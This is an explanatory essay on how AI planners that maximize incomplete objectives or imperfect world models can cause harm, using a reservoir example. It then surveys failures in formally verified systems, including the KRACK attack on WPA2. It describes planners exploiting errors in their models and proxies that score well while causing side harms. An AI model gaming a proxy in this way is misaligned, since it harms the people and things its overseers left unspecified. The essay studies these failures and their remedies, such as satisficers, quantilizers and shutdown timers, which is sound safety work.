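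Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lower limit. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of those attributes a little, which would loosen the constraint and let the robot raise an attribute that counts towards its score. It would then keep changing the world, so that state would not be final.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which this must leave people badly off. The robot will push people below any given level of utility, however low, if the lower limit on some unmentioned attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when the possible states that give people at least a given utility always form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

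Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best mix has 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. A site that maximizes only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. They found that total utility first rises and then falls as the site moves toward this outcome, so a weaker optimizer would have done some good.

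*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe if it maximizes a proxy for what its designers want, unless they specify the proxy with an astronomical number of bits. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can still improve on the present.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument depends on a shared resource. At the reservoir that resource is water, because a cubic metre that runs through the turbines cannot also warm the river by going over the spillway. The geese on the lake use nothing needed to generate power, so a planner maximizing power has no reason to disturb them. The theorem assumes that everything people value competes for a shared resource, which is a strong assumption about a real valley.

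### From objectives to world models

The theorem is about objectives, so the robot might know all about fish but give them no weight. The same pressure applies to a planner whose model omits fish, if the model contains the shared resource and the controls that divide it up. This is because the proof requires only that the robot can find higher-scoring states, and doesn't depend on what it knows about the unmentioned attributes. The two-outlet model contains both the resource and the controls, unlike the model with a single release rate.

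The claim that people can end up arbitrarily badly off may not apply here, since the number of perch can't fall below zero, though losing them all might still be bad enough to matter.

The remedies don't carry over easily either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a suitable incomplete objective is safe if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, but this fails when the robot's model lacks an attribute, for the same reason that side-effect penalties fail. They also consider letting people watch the world and replace the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing, people choose the attributes they currently care about most, and the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react. The guarantee also depends on people seeing every attribute, and at the reservoir somebody would have to count the fish first.

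### Plans that work only in the model

The two-outlet model predicts power correctly, so the company gets the electricity it expects. Most experiments have studied a different failure, model exploitation, in which a planner finds plans that work well only in the model. For example, if the reservoir model overestimated power at low lake levels, the planner would tend to keep the lake low, and the company would get less electricity than the model predicted.

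Some of this happens even when the errors are random. Suppose every plan would really yield 50 megawatts, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4. The model will predict about 60 megawatts for the best-looking of 100 plans, and about 65 for the best-looking of 10,000. The longer search increases the overestimate without producing any more power. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) calls this bias the optimizer's curse.

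How much damage a planner does by exploiting errors in its model depends on how common large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are common enough compared with real differences in quality, a higher score goes with a worse result among the top-scoring options.

Researchers have known about model exploitation for decades. Controllers tuned in simulators routinely exploit the differences between the simulator and real physics, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites robotics research from 1995 on those differences.

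Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how the problem changes as a planner searches longer. They used published neural world models that predict abstract features of future images. In one task, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. In each round the planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and used them to generate the next 300.

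The planner's current plan solved 56 per cent of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 rounds, so the model's estimates of the plans improved as the plans got worse. Scores based on the model's predictions were little better than chance at identifying which plans would fail.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures to a mistake in the training data. In the pictures, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates and still passed its ordinary validation test. The planner then settled on actions that were too large, because the model underestimated how far they would move the agent. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised success after 30 rounds from 39 to 82 per cent. This is good evidence that a long search can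 turn a fault that standard tests miss into frequent failures.

Planners don't always exploit the gaps in their models. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8 per cent. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all its planners overestimated their reward by nearly the same amount. It found no evidence that combining gradient-based optimization with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone did.

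Ordinary accuracy figures don't show which models are at risk. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that a low error on recorded events doesn't show that a model correctly ranks the actions available from the same state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes the point with a theorem. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks two policies in the opposite order from their real-world ranking. Apart from trivial cases, every model that doesn't rank all policies exactly as they rank in the real world is exploitable, even if the planner considers only policies that are close to the best.

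This evidence bears only indirectly on omitted effects. The theorem compares two models with the same states, so it covers wrong predictions about the lake but not a missing variable for fish. In the experiments, exploiting the model made the planner fail at its own task, which somebody would notice, whereas the August plan succeeds at its task while the perch die.

### Asking for enough

One solution is a planner that doesn't maximize. If the company asks for 60 megawatts and a dry town, every plan that provides both is equally good, and the planner has no reason to prefer the coldest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two such designs, a satisficer, which takes the first action that exceeds a threshold, and a quantilizer, which picks at random from a top percentage of actions. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes an ongoing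 project to build agents whose goals are constraints to meet.

Guaranteed safe AI already uses a threshold for safety, but maximizing power among the certified plans still pushes the planner toward gaps in its model. To remove that pressure, the company also has to set a threshold for the task.

A quantilizer that picks at random from the top fifth of plans can make a harm at most five times as frequent as picking at random from all the plans would. The reservoir reaches that limit, because ten of the top 20 plans are harmful and the rate rises from 10 to 50 per cent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely to be safe. But the company picks a plan every summer. Even at 10 per cent a year, the chance of at least one harmful August in ten years is 65 per cent, which matters if the loss is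 permanent.

A satisficer's risk depends on the order in which it evaluates plans. If its search starts with the deep intakes, it may choose a harmful plan as reliably as a maximizer does.

A random choice is also only as safe as the set of plans it draws from. David Dalrymple's Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, discussed in *Safety First*, holds that there is a set of features, understandable to people, that would make humanity's survival very likely if they were all kept near zero. A planner that has done this has nothing left to maximize. But one reader of Dalrymple and colleagues objected that most ways of avoiding catastrophe, as the specification defines it, might still be highly undesirable. If 90 of the reservoir's 100 plans killed the perch, a plan chosen at random would have a 90% chance of killing them.

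*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects these designs to reduce performance significantly and doesn't consider them worth the loss. The table shows how the company might give up the protection without deciding to, by raising its power target a little each year.

### Looking less far ahead

A short planning horizon gives errors less time to accumulate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon,

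H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

where δ is the largest difference between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones, and ε is the size of mistake people will tolerate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Within this horizon, there are no two policies where the model prefers one by more than ε and the world prefers the other by more than ε.

Suppose a reward of 1 represents a day's full power output, the company tolerates a mistake of that size, and δ is 0.001. The safe horizon is then about 33 days. Making the model ten times as accurate extends the horizon to only about 101 days.

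In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple suggests a shutdown timer for a different reason. An AI that will soon shut down gains little from acquiring power that would benefit it only later. This is a sensible way to limit long-term schemes, but a reader of the guaranteed safe AI paper asked whether a time limit also gives up any guarantee about what happens afterwards.

A short planning horizon doesn't protect the perch, because cold water can kill them within minutes. A planner that plans only one day ahead also gives no value to water saved for tomorrow, so it has more reason to run the turbines as hard as it can.

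### Repairing what the planner finds

If a planner's plans keep failing because of the same gap in its model, people can at least find out where the gap is. Advocates of legible models can argue that such gaps are easier to repair when the model is written as code. In an example from *PatchWorld* (2026), a checking program turned a failed prediction about a maze into a change to one part of the code. In *Text2World* (2025), researchers read models written by a language model and classified some of the errors as missing components.

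But people can also repair opaque models. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), Tian and colleagues describe a neural model that predicted a robot arm would pick up a cube even when its grasp missed, and a planner that exploited this error. The researchers retrained the model on the planner's failures, then retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with one model and from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with another.

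No published experiment seems to have tested whether planners exploit legible models less than opaque ones. The closest is *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), which reports that planning through verified code beat planning through a model that made up its predictions. However, the code was both the planner's model and the world it acted in, so there was no gap to exploit. The paper acknowledges that code models "relocate" the gap with reality, leaving the remaining error in the specification and in perception.

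A fair test would delete the same variable from a readable model and from a neural network that makes the same predictions. A planner that uses only the predictions would choose the same plans with either model, so any advantage of readability would have to come from people reading the model. The experimenters could give auditors the planner's highest-ranked plans and time how long they take to find the missing variable with each model.

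Similarly, before it opens the gates, the power company could run the maximizer on the model alone and show the biologist the ten best plans. She might notice that they all use only the deep intakes. She would be less likely to see the pattern in 100 plans shown in random order. This check works only if people can understand the plans. Dalrymple expects that the most important plans for powerful AI may be too complex for people to check, so he wants people to check the model's concepts and the specification instead.

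## Where do audited and verified systems still fail?

Nobody seems to have tried an audited planner on a real river, but engineers have been proving properties of software for decades, and other researchers have tried to break the verified software. People who think auditing only moves errors around should expect a verified system to have about as many as an unverified one, in different places, while people who think it narrows the range of possible errors should expect fewer.

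### Random tests of C compilers

A compiler translates code into instructions for a processor, and a bug in it can make a correct program give a wrong answer without warning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years looking for such bugs with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared a number that summarized the program's final state. If the numbers from two compilers matched and the number from a third differed, the third compiler probably had a bug.

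Each test program must have only one correct answer, though nobody has to know it in advance. Ensuring this took much of the work, because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets the compiler choose in another 52.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two major open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

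One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had written a machine-checked proof for much of it. Besides a handful of crashes, Csmith exposed eight bugs there. Six were in the front end, in code the proof didn't cover. One of them affected the expression

−1 <= (1 && x)

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true whatever x is. CompCert made it false.

The other two came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field for an offset, which can't hold anything below −32,768, but CompCert generated an offset of −44,432. The developers had left this limit out of the description because they assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would catch values that didn't fit, as it did here.

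Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part of a compiler that rewrites a program to make it run better, but it found middle-end bugs in every other compiler it tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six processor-years of trying.

The surviving bugs were at the edges of what the proof covered, as critics of verification can fairly point out, but nothing suggests that the proof caused them. Without it, the front end would presumably have had the same six mistakes, and the middle end would have had some too. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between number types, which are easy to get wrong.

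Csmith doesn't generate text strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or several other common features of C, so the tests provide no evidence about how CompCert handles them. CompCert also compiles only a large subset of C, and it differs from the other compilers in more ways than its proof. Still, Yang and colleagues had tuned Csmith to look for bugs in compilers' middle ends, which makes the lack of bugs found in CompCert's middle end harder to attribute to chance.

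Their method could have failed if different compilers had made the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's student programs did. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suggest that this is because most compiler bugs occur in code that works on an internal form of the program, which differs greatly between compilers. If they are right, a power company that builds a second world model as a check should give it a different internal structure, and hiring a second team to write the same kind of model may help much less.

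### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a server crashes. The protocols for this are hard to implement. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16.

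| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | 0 | |
| Shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 | Verdi assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require each request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report success when the program that checks proofs had crashed |

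The shim layer matters most here because it is where the developers state how they expect the world outside the proof to behave, which makes it a small world model. Chapar's protocol, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. As a result, a reader could see the reply to a message but not the message itself. When Fonseca and colleagues reported this, the developers correctly answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as they assumed. Dalrymple and colleagues attach the same condition to their own guarantees.

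If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, the server trying to help it catch up ran out of stack memory and crashed. The faulty function came from verified code and its logic was correct, but the proof had no variable for memory, much as the reservoir example left out the hillside.

IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and no shim-layer bugs. Its developers had proved that every message would fit in a network packet, whereas oversized messages crashed or silenced Verdi's servers in two cases. This is only weak evidence that modelling more of a system's surroundings leaves fewer unexpected failures, because Verdi was also the only one of the three that saved its data to disk, and three of its bugs were in the code for recovering that data.

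IronFleet filtered out duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about this and didn't count it as a bug, because they defined the guarantee differently, and they added a comment to the code to say so. Fonseca and colleagues admit that the gap wasn't obvious to them at first either, even though they were experts looking for such gaps.

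They went on to build a tool that disables pieces of a program at random and checks whether the program still passes verification. The power company could try something similar. Suppose its planner has always sent some water over the spillway by default. If the engineers remove that behavior and every plan still passes verification, the specification doesn't protect whatever the spilled water was protecting. But the test can't reveal the need for a safeguard that the planner never had.

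The worst of the tool bugs would have let any program pass verification, even one that asserted something false, if the program that checks proofs crashed. The version supplied with IronFleet did crash, because its developers had packaged it with the wrong libraries. Passing verification was therefore no evidence that a program was correct, and reading the model would not have revealed the problem.

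Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems that companies use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing these totals with the 16 bugs they found in verified systems, because the unverified systems are far larger, have many more users and got their bug reports in a different way. They can still compare the kinds of bug, and they found protocol bugs only in systems whose protocols nobody had proved correct.

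That success is real but narrow. Protocol bugs made up about 2 per cent of the sample, while storage and management tools accounted for 70 per cent, and most of those features don't exist in the verified prototypes. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) argues that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, to see which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. Neither study makes that comparison. Fonseca and colleagues found these 16 bugs through eight months of reading code and testing, and the tests they built afterwards could detect 13 of them.

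### A proved handshake on every Wi-Fi network

The WPA2 protocol protects most Wi-Fi connections. When a phone joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 researchers proved that the handshake keeps this key secret and confirms who is at each end. Others proved that the encryption that uses the key is secure as long as it never repeats a nonce with the same key. The nonce, a number meant to be used only once, is a counter that goes up with every packet.

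In 2017 two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, broke the protocol without contradicting either proof. The simplest form of the attack goes like this:

1. The phone and the access point exchange random numbers, and each computes the same key.
2. The access point sends the third message. The phone installs the key, sets its counter to the start and replies with the fourth message.
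3. The attacker blocks the reply.
4. The access point assumes that its third message got lost, so it sends it again.
5. The phone installs the same key again, and its counter goes back to the start.

The phone now encrypts new data with nonces it has already used, which lets the attacker decrypt packets. With some versions of the encryption, the attacker can also forge them. The key stays secret throughout, as the proof guarantees. Vanhoef explains in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the proofs don't model when a device should install the key. In the terms used for the reservoir, the missing link is between the arrival of a message and the value of a counter.

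*Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, still calls the 2005 analysis good and important work that seems to be correct. Readers of that analysis could have checked every line without finding the flaw. Finding it required comparing the handshake proof with the encryption proof and asking what keeps the counter from going back, and different people had analysed the two parts. The original standard was little help, since it described how a device should process the messages but not when. A later amendment included a diagram of the phone's states, and Vanhoef shows that the attack is easy to spot in it, but nobody had spotted it. The handshake went 14 years without a known weakness. Vanhoef remarks that, given the proofs, one would assume the design was secure, and that assumption may have discouraged people from looking.

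Windows and Apple's iOS broke the standard by accepting the third message of the four-way handshake only once. This protected them from the attack on that handshake, so they were safer than implementations that followed the proved design, though a related attack on another handshake worked on both systems.

*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* examines whether such attacks occur because the implementation violates a required property or because the required properties are insufficient. Vanhoef's account of key reinstallation suggests that, for this attack, the required properties were insufficient.

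Repairing the protocol took several attempts. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both their own first countermeasure and the one the standards body had adopted. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to contain the attacks. It includes the handshakes, the encryption and a power-saving sleep mode, which attackers could exploit although it looks irrelevant to security. It also lets the attacker exploit a repeated nonce, whereas earlier models of this type assumed perfect encryption. The known attacks appear in the unpatched model, and the paper proves that certain patches prevent them and a much larger class of others in the model.

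The history of WPA2 therefore supports both sides. The 2005 proof left out a danger that nobody examined for over a decade. But the 2020 model covers more, and later analysts can start from it. People found the new variables by attacking the protocol, though, rather than by reading the proof.

### Two cars and an airliner

Physical systems rarely have proofs of this sort. As with Dickson's Mars lander, engineers may verify the software but must judge the rest by analysis and testing. The three cases below are therefore better evidence about people's assumptions than about verification.

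In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Nothing had broken, so the crash is typical of the hazards that ISO 21448 addresses. The car's backup driver was looking at her phone, and the board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

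The Boeing 737 MAX had been through a formal safety assessment. Its flight software could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that if the software did this by mistake, the pilots would notice and correct it. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

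The safety board's 2019 review found that Boeing had tested that assumption in a simulator by making the tail surface move, without simulating the failed sensor that would cause the movement. A failed sensor also sets off other warnings, including a device that shakes the pilot's control column, so the real crews had to diagnose the fault among several alarms. The board added that the aviation regulator's guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to treat multiple alerts.

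This case should worry advocates of auditing more than the Uber crash does. Boeing's assumption remained in place even though the company had written it down, which advocates say allows people to challenge it, and even though the industry had an experienced regulator.

A more recent and much less harmful failure occurred in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic. The cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed thousands that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go, and Waymo says the outage produced so many requests that they formed a queue. Requesting confirmation was sensible as long as few cars needed it at the same time.

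### What a reader could have seen

| Case | What the model covered | What it left out | Could a reader have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | What each processor instruction does | The size limit of one field | Yes, by comparing it with the processor's manual |
| Chapar | The order of updates on a reliable network | Lost and duplicated packets | Yes, by checking how the servers send updates |
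| Verdi | The logic of the protocol | The memory that the logic uses | Only by asking about something that appears nowhere in the proof |
| IronFleet | Agreement between servers | A rule that each request takes effect once | Yes, but experts missed it at first |
| WPA2 | The secrecy of the key and the identity of both sides | When a device installs the key | Not from either proof alone |
| Uber | Pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles | Pedestrians away from crosswalks | Yes, if the designers had written the rule out |
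| 737 MAX | Pilots' response to an unwanted movement of the tail surface | The other alarms from the same fault | Yes, by asking what would cause the movement |
| Waymo | One car at one dark traffic light | Many cars asking for help at once | Yes, by asking how many requests the staff could handle |

The last column is a judgement, and hindsight makes it too favorable, because anyone who already knows about the cockpit alarms will find it natural to ask about them. A fairer test would give the original documents, mixed with documents from systems that worked, to engineers who have never heard of the accident and count how many raise the right question.

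Even allowing for some hindsight, most of these omissions were at interfaces, such as those between a protocol and a network, a handshake and a cipher, or a sensor and a pilot. Fonseca and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their 16 bugs. The interface code containing those bugs was typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the code that was assumed to be correct in the proofs. An auditor with only a week would do well to start with the interface code.

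### Why a list of accidents gives no rate

A table of failures can't show how often audits fail, because it includes only cases where reviewers missed something. Suppose 1,000 projects each contain one dangerous omission. Careful reviewers might catch 900 of them, and careless ones only 100. Either way, some of the missed omissions will lead to accidents, and investigators will publish reports on those. A reader couldn't tell from ten such reports whether reviewers catch 90 per cent of omissions or 10 per cent.

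To measure how much checking narrows the set, someone has to count errors both with it and without it:

reduction = 1 − (errors left in checked systems / errors left in comparable unchecked systems)

If checking only moves errors elsewhere, there are as many errors with checking as without it, and the reduction is zero. Accident reports include some of the errors that occur despite checking, but they don't show how many would have occurred without it.

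Yang and colleagues come closest to supplying both, since they ran the same tool, Csmith, on verified and unverified compilers. They found no wrong translations by the middle end in CompCert and some in every other compiler, so the estimated reduction is 100 per cent. The true figure may be lower, because Csmith may have missed bugs. Their totals for whole compilers don't give a usable ratio, because they spent most of their effort on GCC and LLVM, whose developers fixed bugs quickly, and stopped testing most of the commercial compilers after finding a few bugs in each. Fonseca and colleagues also have an unverified group, but they used it to learn which parts of real systems fail, and it supports only the weaker conclusion that one kind of bug disappeared.

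On this evidence, verification reduces errors in the properties that people have proved. Verified code can lack one of those properties only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification or the verifier, which should be much rarer than a single mistake. The critics' claim that verification merely moves errors is accurate for everything outside the proof, including the memory that Verdi's verified code used up.

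### From compilers to rivers

How much of this applies to a reservoir depends on which part of CompCert a world model resembles. The proved middle end translates one mathematical object into another and doesn't have to match anything in nature. A world model consists almost entirely of claims about things outside it, so it most resembles CompCert's description of the processor and the assumptions in the shim layers. The omissions were in those parts, even though they described processors, networks and disks, which, unlike a river valley, people had designed and written manuals for.

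The studies also provide more evidence about machine-checked proof than about human review. A computer checked the proofs about CompCert's middle end, so no step was skipped through fatigue or assumption. Auditing a world model, like reviewing a specification, relies on people. The evidence on human review is thinner and less encouraging, and it includes the reviews of IronFleet's specification, the 2005 analysis of WPA2 and Boeing's safety assessment.

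Testing is also much faster for software. Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through successive versions of GCC and LLVM in about a week and a half, while predictions about the reservoir in August can be tested only once a year. They could find mistakes by comparing compilers because the C standard defines the right answer. If two models of a river disagree about the fish, at least one of them is wrong, but finding out which requires observing the river.

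The method Fonseca and colleagues used to test the shim layers does carry over well. They deliberately exposed the layers to out-of-order packets, half-finished disk writes and false error messages. Engineers can do the same to a simulated reservoir by jamming a gate, freezing a gauge or filling the lake overnight, and see which assumption fails first. They can look for omitted causes this way even if nobody can say what would jam the gate.

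The engineering record contains almost no evidence about omitted effects. People investigated the road and aviation failures because those failures immediately hurt someone or blocked traffic. Researchers found the software faults by looking for crashes, wrong results and gaps in the guarantees, not for effects on anything else. Csmith compared only the numbers that the programs printed at the end. A compiler whose programs printed the right numbers but used ten times as much electricity would have passed every test, much as the August plan passes while the river gets colder.
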